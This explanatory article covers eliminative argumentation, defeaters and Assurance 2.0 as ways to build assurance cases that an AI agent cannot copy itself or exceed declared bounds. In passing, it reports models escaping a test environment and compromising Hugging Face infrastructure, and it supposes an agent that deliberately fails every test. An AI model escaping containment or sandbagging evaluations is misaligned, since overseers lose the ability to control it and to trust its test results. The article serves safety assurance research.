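# Eliminative argumentation and defeaters in assurance arguments that an AI system stays within declared bounds

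## What does a developer claim when it says an AI system stays within bounds?

Eliminative argumentation is a method for deciding how far to trust a claim about a system. Its users list the reasons the claim could be false, called defeaters, and try to rule them out one at a time. The method is part of safety assurance, the branch of engineering in which engineers argue in writing that a reactor or an aircraft will not do unacceptable harm. Since 2024, AI companies and researchers have written such arguments about AI systems. Many of these depend on a bound claim, which is a claim that the system cannot, or will not, exceed a stated limit on its abilities, actions or reach.

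In an invented example, the developer of an AI agent called Agent A claims, "Agent A, in its declared configuration, cannot copy itself to another computer and keep running there." The declared configuration is the exact system the claim covers: the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), its prompts, tools, memory and permissions, and the setting in which people use it. The evidence is 60 test attempts at such copying, none of which succeeded.

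### Ability, behaviour and reach

The developer could set three kinds of bound on Agent A. A bound on ability means that the agent cannot set up a working copy of itself because it lacks the skill. A bound on behaviour means that it will not do so, whether or not it could. A bound on reach means that it cannot affect some part of the world, such as any machine outside the company's network, however skilled it is and whatever it tries.

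Different facts would refute each of these claims. Suppose testers watch Agent A try to copy itself, unprompted, and fail. The attempt counts against a bound on behaviour, while the failure, if anything, supports a bound on ability. If Agent A instead succeeds in copying itself to a second machine inside the company's network, that refutes the bound on ability but not the bound on reach.

Published wording tends to mix bounds on ability with bounds on behaviour. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a sample argument that a system is incapable of serious harm however anyone modifies it, and supports this partly with training that makes the system refuse forbidden instructions. Refusals are evidence for a bound on behaviour, but a system that refuses may still have the ability to cause serious harm, and whoever modifies it may train the refusal away.

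### Who asks for bounds, and why

The demand that developers demonstrate bounds comes largely from people who fear that humans will lose control of advanced AI. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 policy plan, lists conditions meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, including "no unbounded AIs". Andrea Miotti, who worked on the plan, explained the phrase in an interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Miotti said that bridge builders calculate beforehand how many cars a bridge can carry, whereas AI developers train a model first and find out what it can do afterwards, sometimes a year later. Miotti wants developers to be able to state before deployment what a system will and will not be able to do under given conditions, and puts the burden of proof on the company when the question is whether a system could break out of its environment. Miotti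 thinks this is fairly easy for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which outputs only protein structures. Miotti believes general systems can have bounds too, but concedes that nobody has managed it.

Sources differ on what counts as a bound. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief from ControlAI, defines an unbounded AI as one for which no robust argument shows that it won't use the capabilities of concern. A system with dangerous abilities could therefore count as bounded, given good enough reasons to expect that it won't use them. *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 essay by Mateusz, instead defines a system as unbounded when nobody can put a justified upper limit on its capabilities that would rule out catastrophe. Mateusz hopes for systems that are very capable in one domain and harmless outside it. For example, a laboratory assistant that searches for drugs would need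 to know chemistry, but would have to lack the computer skills to replicate itself or smuggle itself out of its developer's servers.

That works better for the chemist than for another of the essay's examples, a software-writing agent that must lack the ability to insert deliberate vulnerabilities. It is hard to see how an agent could be good at writing software and lack that ability. Mateusz uses the term "high-risk" for domains where the beneficial skills are hard to separate from the harmful ones. In those domains a developer will probably have to rely on bounds of behaviour or reach instead.

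A related proposal concerns risk rather than the system's abilities. *Affirmative safety* (2024) would require developers of high-risk AI to present evidence that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds that a regulator sets.

### What the claim has to specify

The claim that an AI system "cannot copy itself" is too incomplete to check. First, it doesn't specify the system. Mateusz points out that a model can have different abilities on its own than it has inside a larger system. Software that lets it act in steps and use tools may add some abilities, and monitoring may remove others. The claim about Agent A therefore names a declared configuration. If the agent is later given a new tool, the 60 tests will have been run on a different system.

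Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, ask for three more things. First, the developer has to describe the deployment setting, including the users, online services and physical infrastructure that the system will deal with. Second, it has to name a deployment window, the period for which the argument holds, and a regulator has to reassess the system before the developer extends that window. Third, the probability of the bad outcome within the window must fall below a threshold, which they give as 0.1% in an example.

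The claim about Agent A specifies the setting, as part of the configuration, but not a time period or a probability threshold. Taken literally, it means that the copying has no chance of ever succeeding. A more modest claim might be that the chance of a successful copy during six months of use is below 0.1%.

A threshold inside a claim differs from confidence in the claim, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun and whose predictions of sun come true 19 times in 20. The 95% measures how reliable the forecasts are and isn't part of the prediction, which is just "sun". A developer can therefore choose between a stronger claim that deserves less confidence and a weaker claim that deserves more.

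### Assurance cases

A demonstration of this kind usually takes the form of an assurance case, called a safety case when the property is safety. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides it into three parts: a claim that states the property, evidence about the system's design and construction, and a structured argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. No assurance case gives an absolute guarantee, because its writers cannot, in finite time, cover every circumstance the system will meet and everything that could go wrong.

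Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses the example of an insulin infusion pump, with the top claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Hawkins defines the terms before arguing for the claim. A design document specifies the pump, a user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the makers have reduced every hazard as low as is reasonably practicable. The pump's hazard log lists three hazards: the patient's blood sugar falls too low, it rises too high, or the pump causes an infection. Hawkins therefore splits the top claim into three sub-claims, one for each hazard, and keeps splitting until evidence supports a sub-claim directly. For low blood sugar, that evidence might include measurements of the doses the pump delivers.

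If the log omits a fourth hazard, the pump can be dangerous even though all three sub-claims are true. A careful case therefore adds a side-claim, also called a warrant, to justify the step from the sub-claims to the main claim. In this example, the side-claim is that the log contains every credible hazard.

Older methods of assurance had no explicit argument. Engineers investigated accidents and wrote the lessons into rules. Rushby recounts that in 1862, 204 miners suffocated at Hartley Colliery in England when a broken pumping beam blocked the only shaft, and a law then required every seam to have at least two ways out. Such rules work well against kinds of accident that have already happened, but much less well against the new ways a new kind of machine can fail. This is the main reason to ask a developer for a reasoned case about its particular system.

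According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965. Hawkins links the practice's development to three disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The practice has since spread to railways, cars, medicine and defence.

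Safety cases reached frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, in 2024. Clymer and colleagues proposed a framework for them that March. In October, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) set out what a safety case would contain: the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence, and the scope within which the case holds. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

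Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field, doubt that AI developers have adopted much more than the name "safety case". In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case begins at the design stage and shapes the design. AI developers mostly write theirs after development, when they test a finished model and report that they found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that getting through a test without crashing does not make an aircraft engine safe. The objection applies strongly to Agent A, whose developer has offered 60 tests but no information about how it built the agent.

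### Why "cannot" is hard to support

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments by the reason a developer gives for the system being safe. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. In a control argument, the developer claims that the measures around the system would stop it from causing the harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system could cause the harm but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended.

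The claim about Agent A could rest on inability or on control, and its wording doesn't show which. The argument is from inability if the agent lacks the knowledge to install itself on a new machine. If it has that knowledge but a firewall blocks it, the argument is from control, and the developer needs to give readers evidence about the firewall.

Inability arguments are attractive because developers can make them without establishing what the system is inclined to do. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on them first, then move to arguments based on control and later trustworthiness as systems grew stronger. Google DeepMind made an inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. As summarized in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company claimed that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals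 its developers did not intend.

In the standard argument that an AI system cannot cause a particular harm, a red team (people whose job is to attack the system) works out strategies by which the system or its users could cause it. The team then designs proxy tasks that any system able to carry out those strategies could also do. The developer trains the model specifically to do these tasks, and the model still fails. To reach the conclusion, the developer must also argue that the training would have brought out the ability if it existed, that the model will not acquire it during the deployment window, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users and the AI itself. Clymer and colleagues single out the last premise as difficult, since a red team is unlikely to think of everything.

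"Agent A cannot copy itself" is a universal negative, covering every prompt, every sequence of tool calls and every route out of the machine. Testers can refute it with one successful attempt but cannot prove it with any number of failed ones. Failed attempts are not even strong statistical evidence. An agent that succeeds on 1 attempt in 100 would still fail 60 independent attempts in a row about 55% of the time (0.99^60 ≈ 0.547). This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the testers drew out the agent's best performance.

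Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can show that a system has an ability but can't set an upper limit on its abilities. They point to a hacking benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of software flaw, a score they attribute to the testers' failure to draw out what the model could do. They add that assessing misuse by people requires knowing only what people can get a model to do, whereas a system acting on its own might use abilities that no tester found. By October 2026, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) treated it as common knowledge that capability tests can show an ability is present but can't show it is absent.

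Clymer and colleagues give more weight to one kind of failure. If a developer trains a model on worked examples of a task and it still cannot do the task, they count that as strong evidence of inability, at least for strategies like those in the examples. Both positions still make the value of a failed attempt depend on how hard somebody tried to make it succeed, so "0 out of 60" means little until the developer describes that effort.

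A developer also can't safely claim that a system is unable to exceed its bounds just because it lacks the necessary access. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that a highly autonomous system could obtain that access without anyone intending it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. After that incident, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) concludes that inability arguments will probably stop being viable for the most capable systems. They may remain viable for years for weaker and narrower systems.

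### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for information that supports a belief and overlook information that would refute it. Safety cases are prone to it because their writers start from the conclusion and then look for support. The standard example is the safety case for a British military aircraft.

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had been judged safe in a safety case finished the year before. The safety case had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to passages from the official inquiry quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

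The inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the original manufacturers wrote the case and nobody from the base that flew the aircraft took part. The finished document left 40% of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the fatal one, and officials signed it off during a slide presentation.

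Money and laziness contributed, but the review put much of the blame on the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case's writers treated a long run without a disaster as proof that none could happen, and saw no need to ask how one might. This is the reasoning behind Agent A's 60 tests, on a larger scale. Haddon-Cave summarized the problem by saying that people used safety cases to argue that a platform was safe when they should have examined why it might not be, which made the cases self-fulfilling prophecies.

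Care alone may not prevent confirmation bias. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research according to which a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea for AI by proposing that outside experts write a risk case against the system, which the regulator would read alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them.

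A less drastic remedy is to keep the safety case but require its writers to include the doubts in it. Rushby compares a defeater, which is a way for an argument to go wrong, to a hazard, which is a way for a system to go wrong. A defeater may challenge the claim itself, the evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. Agent A's case could have defeaters of all three kinds. An earlier version of the agent may have copied itself while nobody was testing it. The script that scored the 60 attempts may have recorded a success as a failure. Or the testers may have stopped each attempt after ten minutes, although a customer will leave the agent running all weekend.

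## How does eliminative argumentation build confidence?

In eliminative argumentation, confidence in a claim rises only when somebody removes a reason to doubt it, so evidence that merely agrees with the claim adds nothing. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute proposed a first version of the method in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*. They developed it in a short paper in 2013 and gave it its present name in a longer report in 2015.

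The method combines eliminative induction with a classification, from modern philosophy, of the ways a reasonable argument can fail. Eliminative induction is a theory of how hypotheses gain support that goes back to Francis Bacon.

### Bacon, Cohen and Schum

Bacon published his scientific method in 1620. To study heat, a scientist would draw up one table of cases where heat is present, such as sunlight and lightning, a second of similar cases where it is absent, and a third of cases where its degree varies. An explanation had to fit all of them, and a single counterexample was enough to reject it. Bacon dismissed reasoning that only lists favourable cases. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, a NASA memorandum, writes that Bacon also intended to establish degrees of certainty but never explained how.

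The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen added the degrees in the twentieth century. One of his examples was Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put a transparent source of sugar on blue cardboard and watched whether bees returned to it. If they did, they might have been following the colour, a smell or a shape. Von Frisch settled the matter by changing the smell and the shape, because repeating the same trial, even a thousand times, would not have settled it.

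In Cohen's system, each field of study has a list of circumstances that can falsify its hypotheses, with the most dangerous first. The first test varies the first circumstance, the second varies the first two together, and so on. If a hypothesis passes the first i of n tests, Cohen gives it the grade i|n, read "i out of n" and called its Baconian probability. Repeating a test may lower the grade by exposing an earlier mistake, but it can never raise the grade, because it doesn't show that the hypothesis holds in any new kind of circumstance.

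David Schum, who studied evidence in law and other fields, extended the system to chains of reasoning. Suppose a witness testifies that an event occurred. The witness may be lying, may believe something their senses gave no evidence for, or may have misperceived what happened. A court can question the witness on each point, and any question it leaves unanswered at one step weakens all the later steps too. The inference about Agent A is also a chain, from a log entry to what the agent did in the test, and then to what it can do for a customer.

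### The three types of defeater

Stephen Toulmin argued in 1958 that everyday arguments depend on general rules that usually hold but have exceptions. John Pollock, who developed a theory of such reasoning, distinguished rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. Henry Prakken later drew attention to a third kind, undermining defeaters. The 2013 paper *Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, illustrates all three with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. The argument relies on the inference rule "If X is a bird, X can fly."

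A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false. In the example, Tweety turns out to be a penguin. An undermining defeater is a reason to think the evidence is wrong or invalid, as when Tweety turns out to be a bat. Bats fly, so the conclusion happens to be true, but the argument no longer gives a reason to believe it. An undercutting defeater is a condition under which the evidence could be true and the conclusion still false. For example, Tweety may belong to a species that flies but be too young to fly.

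Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between rebutting and undercutting is subtle. They illustrate it with an argument adapted from Toulmin, that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. If Harry has renounced his citizenship, the conclusion is false, so this is a rebutting defeater. If both of his parents were foreigners who had not legally settled in Bermuda, being born there did not make him British. He may still have become British later, so this defeater only undercuts the argument. If Harry was born in London, the premise is false, though he could well be British.

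Sorting defeaters this way mainly helps the writer of an assurance case find them, because the writer can check each claim, piece of evidence and inference rule in turn. A defeater's type matters less once it is found, since the writer aims to eliminate it whether it would prove the claim false or only leave it unsupported. *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* splits undercutting defeaters into three types, one of which concerns whether the inference rule applies to the case.

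### The keypad example

Goodenough and colleagues demonstrate the method on a medical device whose users enter settings on a keypad. They start with the claim that the designers have dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad's design. They then ask what would show the claim to be false, and propose three rebutting defeaters. A user might press two keys at once by accident, different users might interpret the key markings differently, or one press might register twice (key bounce). Goodenough and colleagues recommend finding the defeaters before thinking about how to eliminate them, because the defeaters determine what the rest of the argument has to do.

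The next step is to write down the inference rule that an ordinary safety case leaves unstated: if the designers have dealt with all the identified design errors, they have dealt with entry errors caused by the design. As with the insulin pump's hazard log, the list of errors may be incomplete. That possibility is an undercutting defeater, and it goes next to the rule in the diagram, which is called a confidence map.

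The next step is to refine the doubts by replacing general ones with more specific ones. The paper does this for the markings. Eliminating the doubt about them requires support for a narrower claim, that the markings are unambiguous. Experts who review the design might find an ambiguity, or users might make errors traced to the markings. The paper addresses the first possibility with a design review that found no ambiguities, and the second with logs that show no user errors.

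A conventional safety case would stop there. Eliminative argumentation also involves asking how each piece of evidence could be wrong, and how it could be right while the markings were still ambiguous. Here, this raises six more specific doubts.

| Evidence | Doubt | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review found no ambiguities | The experts did not review the current design | Undermining | Eliminated |
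| Design review found no ambiguities | The review process was deficient | Undercutting | Eliminated |
| Logs show no user errors | The logs are inaccurate | Undermining | Eliminated |
| Logs show no user errors | There were too few trials to meet every situation that would expose an ambiguity | Undercutting | Eliminated |
| Logs show no user errors | The users were atypical | Undercutting | Open |
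| Logs show no user errors | The conditions of use were atypical | Undercutting | Open |

The argument eliminates the doubt about the review process, for example, with the claim that the reviewers followed accepted practice for such reviews, which is treated as raising no further doubt. The last two doubts have no answer yet. The logs might be accurate and cover plenty of trials, but if everyone in the trials already knew a similar device, or if the trials took place in a quiet, well-lit room, an error-free record would be weak evidence that a tired nurse on a dark ward would avoid errors.

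The map for this claim contains eight defeaters, including two general ones (that a review might find ambiguities, and that users might make errors). Only the six nearest the leaves, or the ends of the map's branches, are counted. Eliminating these specific doubts also eliminates the general ones they replaced, so counting both would count the same doubt twice. Four of the six are eliminated, which gives the claim a Baconian probability of 4|6. This applies only to the markings. The larger claim about the keypad still faces the doubts about double presses, key bounce and design errors that nobody has thought of.

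### When to stop, and what to do if a doubt is right

A critic can keep raising doubts forever. In the keypad case, a critic could question accepted practice for design reviews, and then the research that supports it. Goodenough and colleagues concede this and stop where a claim is obvious enough that no further doubt seems credible. In their view, engineers always stop somewhere, and the map only shows where. By Graydon's account, the 2015 report uses two marks for such points. One is for inference rules that are true by definition and so cannot fail. The other, "assumed OK", is for places where the author judges that another doubt would be unproductive, and a reviewer can challenge any of those judgments.

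The stopping points are therefore a good place for a reviewer to start. They show where the case's author decided to trust something without further argument, and such decisions are easy to miss in a conventional safety case.

Sometimes an investigation shows that a defeater holds. In the 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a system that occasionally fails at low temperatures. Its makers can repair it or narrow the claim, such as by telling customers not to use it below freezing. In the slides *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) adds that the makers may also find a mistake in the failure report, or may accept the failure and have less confidence in the claim. If Agent A copied itself in one test with the help of a cloud-storage tool, its developer could remove the tool or stop claiming that the agent cannot copy itself when it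 has one. Either change replaces the original claim, so the developer would have to check the remaining evidence against the new configuration or the new claim.

### What a passed test is worth

Goodenough and colleagues write that a successful test result is "by itself, meaningless". They mean that a test supports a claim only by removing doubts about it, so whoever offers the test has to name those doubts.

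The 2012 report gives the example of a program with four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an egregious error, defined as one that makes every run of the block fail. One test runs through blocks 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds, which removes three of the four rebutting defeaters and leaves the one about block 3. Repeating that test would be irrelevant because it would remove no more defeaters. A test that ran block 3 would be useful because it could remove the remaining one.

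Three undermining defeaters cast doubt on the reported results of even the first run: the method of judging success may be unreliable, the results may come from an earlier version of the program, or the record of which blocks ran may be wrong. Goodenough and colleagues leave all three open. They eliminate the only undercutting defeater, because the inference from "every block ran successfully" to "no block has an egregious error" is true by definition. In total, they eliminate four of the eight defeaters, written 4|8.

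The paper contrasts this with ordinary probability. If each of the four blocks has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an egregious error, the program has a 99.6% chance of having none before anyone tests it (0.999^4 ≈ 0.996). After the test only block 3 is in doubt, and the chance rises to 99.9%. The probability barely changes, whereas the count of eliminated rebutting defeaters goes from 0|4 to 3|4. The paper finds the count more insightful. But the count measures how much of the program has been checked, and a customer deciding whether to rely on the program also needs to know how likely it is to be sound. The paper accepts this for claims such as "the system is safe", and suggests putting the probability into the claim itself, for instance "safe with 99.99% probability". The defeaters are then reasons to doubt that figure.

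Statistical tests also build confidence by eliminating doubts. A developer might need 15,000 successful tests to eliminate the doubt that a system fails more often than the claim allows. Goodenough and colleagues say that 30,000 successful tests would not increase confidence in that claim further, because the doubt is already gone. The extra tests could support a stronger claim, with a lower failure rate, but the developer would have to make that claim to benefit from them.

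If Agent A's 60 failed attempts were independent and all alike, they make a success rate above about 5% unlikely for attempts of that kind (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). They don't remove doubts about other prompts, longer runs or other routes out of the machine. The developer could instead have used the 60 attempts to try each combination of six prompts, five routes and two run lengths once. Cohen's reasoning favours that kind of variety.

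However, for a fixed number of runs, more variety means less repetition of each test. An egregious error, by definition, makes every run fail, so one successful run rules out a block of such errors. But Agent A may behave differently each time it gets the same prompt, so one failed attempt to make it leave its bounds hardly eliminates the doubt about that combination of prompt, route and run length. Its developer needs both variety and repetition, and the count of eliminated defeaters doesn't show whether each was tested often enough.

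### Counting doubts

In the notation that Goodenough and colleagues take from Cohen, 0|n means no confidence in a claim, because nobody has eliminated any of the n identified doubts. It doesn't mean that the claim is false. Total confidence is written n|n and means that no identified doubt remains. The notation can't be reduced like a fraction, because 2|4 leaves two doubts open and 1|2 leaves only one.

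That definition counts only the doubts a developer has identified. A developer who thinks of one doubt and eliminates it scores 1|1, which is total confidence, while a more careful developer who thinks of 40 and eliminates 38 scores 38|40. If the careful developer then discovers another doubt, the score becomes 38|41, even though the developer now knows more about the system. A regulator who rewarded high scores would therefore give developers a reason not to look for doubts.

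Counting also treats trivial and fatal doubts alike. Graydon imagines a claim about software that rests on a test report, with two defeaters. One is that the testers tested the wrong version, and the other is that random memory errors corrupted the report while somebody was typing it. The first would destroy the argument and could easily happen, while the second is close to absurd. Yet a developer who eliminates only one of them scores 1|2, whichever one it is.

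Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge in their 2012 report that not all defeaters are equally likely and that the numbers should reflect this. In a later paper, which Graydon quotes, they instead argue that weights are not essential, because developers would not pad a case with doubts that hardly matter, just as they would not list wildly improbable hazards to look thorough. Graydon replies that the numbers can mislead even when everyone is honest, because two analysts can divide the same uncertainty into different numbers of doubts.

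An example from Goodenough and colleagues supports this. Their program has four blocks but only two paths from start to finish, and the test covers one of those paths. If the developer argues that no path contains an egregious error, the score on rebutting defeaters is 1|2. If the developer argues that no block contains one, the score is 3|4, although the program and the test are the same. Goodenough and colleagues conclude that one cannot compare scores from different arguments. Both versions leave one doubt open, and in the 2013 paper they say that they are interested in the open doubts, while the denominator "is not so interesting".

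This is good advice, but it doesn't make the count reliable, because the number of open doubts also depends on wording. Merging the keypad's two open doubts into one, that the trials were unlike real use, would change the score from 4|6 to 4|5 and leave a single open doubt, though nobody had learned anything about the keypad. With either wording, nobody has shown that the trial users and conditions were typical. A decision-maker can act on that by ordering trials on a real ward, without knowing either score.

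Graydon's deeper objection is that the count isn't what Cohen meant by Baconian probability, because Cohen's i|n was a rank. All hypotheses of one kind faced the same tests in the same order, and each test included the earlier ones, so a hypothesis that passed the fourth test always had better support than one that passed only the third. The rank did not show how much better. Cohen considered counting tests but rejected the idea because some circumstances matter more than others. For hypotheses about birds' plumage, for example, whether a bird is mating may matter more than the temperature.

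Eliminative argumentation keeps the notation but drops the fixed order and the cumulative tests, so a claim with 3|6 may deserve more confidence than one with 4|6 if the three eliminated defeaters were the serious ones. Graydon points out that restoring the order would help only a little, because ranks can be compared only between inferences of the same type that face the same list of defeaters. A regulator therefore could not set one pass mark, such as 9|10, for every safety case. Graydon recommends renaming the count and warns that nobody has tested whether it helps more than it misleads. The count may still be useful, but anyone who wants to use it has to show that it is.

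People continued to count defeaters despite these objections. fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases* describes a software tool that labels a claim with figures such as 15/29, meaning that 15 of 29 defeaters have been ruled out, and lets users weight parts of the argument by importance. Weighting addresses the complaint about trivial doubts, but somebody has to choose the weights, and the result still depends on how the analyst divided the doubts.

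Two of the method's originators have since used a simpler scale. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) rate confidence as unknown, low, moderate or high, and require authors to explain the rating. In one example, the doubt is that a sorting routine has a defect. Code inspection and successful unit tests together give only moderate confidence that it has none, because neither can prove the absence of defects. A formal proof would raise confidence to high. Diemert and colleagues also prefer to say they "resolve" a doubt, since evidence often reduces it to an acceptable level without eliminating it.

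With this scale, engineers have to judge the strength of the evidence openly, whereas with the count they made that judgement implicitly when they chose what to list. Two engineers may still disagree about whether confidence is moderate or high, but their disagreement will be about the evidence. How to combine many such ratings into one for the whole case is still a research question.

Diemert and colleagues acknowledge that listing doubts has a more basic limit. It replaces the question of whether the sub-claims fully support the main claim with the question of whether the list of doubts is complete. Philosophers have the same worry about eliminative reasoning in general. *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026), the abstract of a talk, mentions influential eliminative arguments that failed because of alternatives their proponents could not have foreseen.

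In the original version of eliminative argumentation, an author could support a claim only by eliminating defeaters, not with sub-claims. Diemert and colleagues allow sub-claims because they help break up complex claims. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) still calls the method a "contrary approach", because its users argue for a claim by refuting the reasons it could be false. Companies have also adopted the method, including BlackBerry QNX, which used it to certify its operating system in 2018.

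## How does Assurance 2.0 handle defeaters?

Assurance 2.0 is the main rival to eliminative argumentation. Its developers are Robin Bloomfield, of the safety consultancy Adelard and City, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International. They designed it mainly for conventional systems such as aircraft flight controls and nuclear power plants. Users first build a positive argument, which supports a claim directly from sub-claims and evidence, and then attack that argument with defeaters. The defeaters play no active part in the finished case, because by then users have refuted them, repaired the argument or the system in response, or knowingly accepted the doubts that remain.

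### A positive argument without gaps

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) require that at every step of reasoning, the sub-claims and the side-claim together guarantee the claim above them. They call this style natural language deductivism. In many other safety cases, the sub-claims only make the main claim likely. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, if the sub-claims and side-claim merely "strongly suggest" the claim above them, either the step is a fallacy or a sub-claim is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw.

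Barrett and colleagues illustrate this with an invented fragment of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. The claim is that if a new type of attack appears, the developer will detect it and take the AI system offline within seven days. Three sub-claims give time limits for detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting the system down. These limits don't guarantee that the whole process takes at most seven days, because time could pass between activities. Barrett and colleagues therefore add a side-claim that the activities follow each other without delay. With this addition the conclusion follows, and a reviewer who knows how slowly companies make such decisions can see that the side-claim is the one to challenge.

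Evidence can't guarantee a claim in this way, so Assurance 2.0 splits the use of evidence into two steps. The first establishes "something measured", for example that none of the 60 attempts to make Agent A copy itself succeeded. The second infers "something useful" from that, for example that Agent A cannot copy itself. To judge the second step, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend measures of how well the evidence separates the claim from its alternatives. One, from wartime codebreaking, is log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)], where E is the evidence and C the claim.

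If Agent A cannot copy itself, as claimed, all 60 attempts are certain to fail. If it succeeds on 1 attempt in 100, there is still a 55% chance that all 60 fail, so this result is less than twice as likely under the claim as under this alternative. If the agent can copy itself but deliberately fails every test, 60 failures are again certain. The likelihood ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the tests don't distinguish the claim from that alternative.

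### Indefeasibility

In Assurance 2.0, an argument is good enough for developers to stop working on it when it is indefeasible. In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2020) calls a case indefeasibly justified when "we cannot imagine" any new information that would make us retract our belief in it.

The idea comes from attempts to define knowledge. Since Plato, philosophers had commonly taken knowledge to be justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases in which somebody has a justified true belief that doesn't seem to be knowledge. Rushby explains the problem with an older example from Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two. It is two, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago.

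Some philosophers responded that a justification yields knowledge only if it has no defeaters, meaning claims that would make the belief unjustified if the person came to believe them. "The clock has stopped" is a defeater for Alice's belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* classes defeaters outside a person's perspective, like this one, as propositional. Mental state defeaters include the person's own experiences and beliefs.

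This definition has trouble with the case of Tom Grabit. We see someone who looks just like Tom steal a library book. Unknown to us, Tom's mother claims that he is away and has an identical twin who is in the library. Her claim would defeat our belief that Tom stole the book. But she has dementia, there is no twin, and Tom did steal it. The definition therefore has to allow for defeaters that are themselves defeated, which could lead to an infinite regress. Rushby does not follow the philosophical debate further, since engineers care about well-justified beliefs, not badly justified ones that happen to be true.

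Rushby's version also makes a larger change by replacing the philosophers' condition about which defeaters exist with one about which defeaters people can imagine. Alice would meet Rushby's condition if it could never occur to her that clocks stop. The method therefore needs reviewers who can think of defeaters that Alice would miss.

One objection Rushby answers is that checking every potential defeater would cost too much. Rushby replies that if a case is indefeasible, its developers can quickly dismiss most new defeaters for reasons they have already recorded. For the same reason, the indefeasibility standard should help them turn away reviewers who raise frivolous doubts. This is plausible near the end of a project, but at the start nobody knows whether the case is indefeasible. Another objection is that nobody can know they have thought of everything. Rushby replies that the standard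 is valuable because it is so demanding, since developers have to argue that they have. That may motivate developers, but it doesn't ensure that their list of defeaters is complete.

### How an open defeater reaches the top claim

Bloomfield and colleagues give rules for working out which parts of a case are in question. Every claim is true, false or unsupported. A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported unless it is marked as an assumption. A claim that rests on sub-claims is true if all of them and the side-claim are true, and unsupported otherwise. One unsupported claim at the bottom of the tree therefore makes every claim above it unsupported, including the top claim.

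A defeater can point to any part of the argument, including another defeater, and its effect on a claim depends on whether it is exploratory or exact. An exploratory defeater can express any concern, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". An exact defeater is the negation of the claim it points to, and authors use it as a step in the argument.

| State of the defeater | Effect if exploratory | Effect if exact |
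|---|---|---|
| Refuted (false) | The claim stands as if the defeater were absent | The claim is true |
| Sustained (true) | The claim is unsupported | The claim is false |
| Open (unsupported) | The claim is unsupported | The claim is unsupported |

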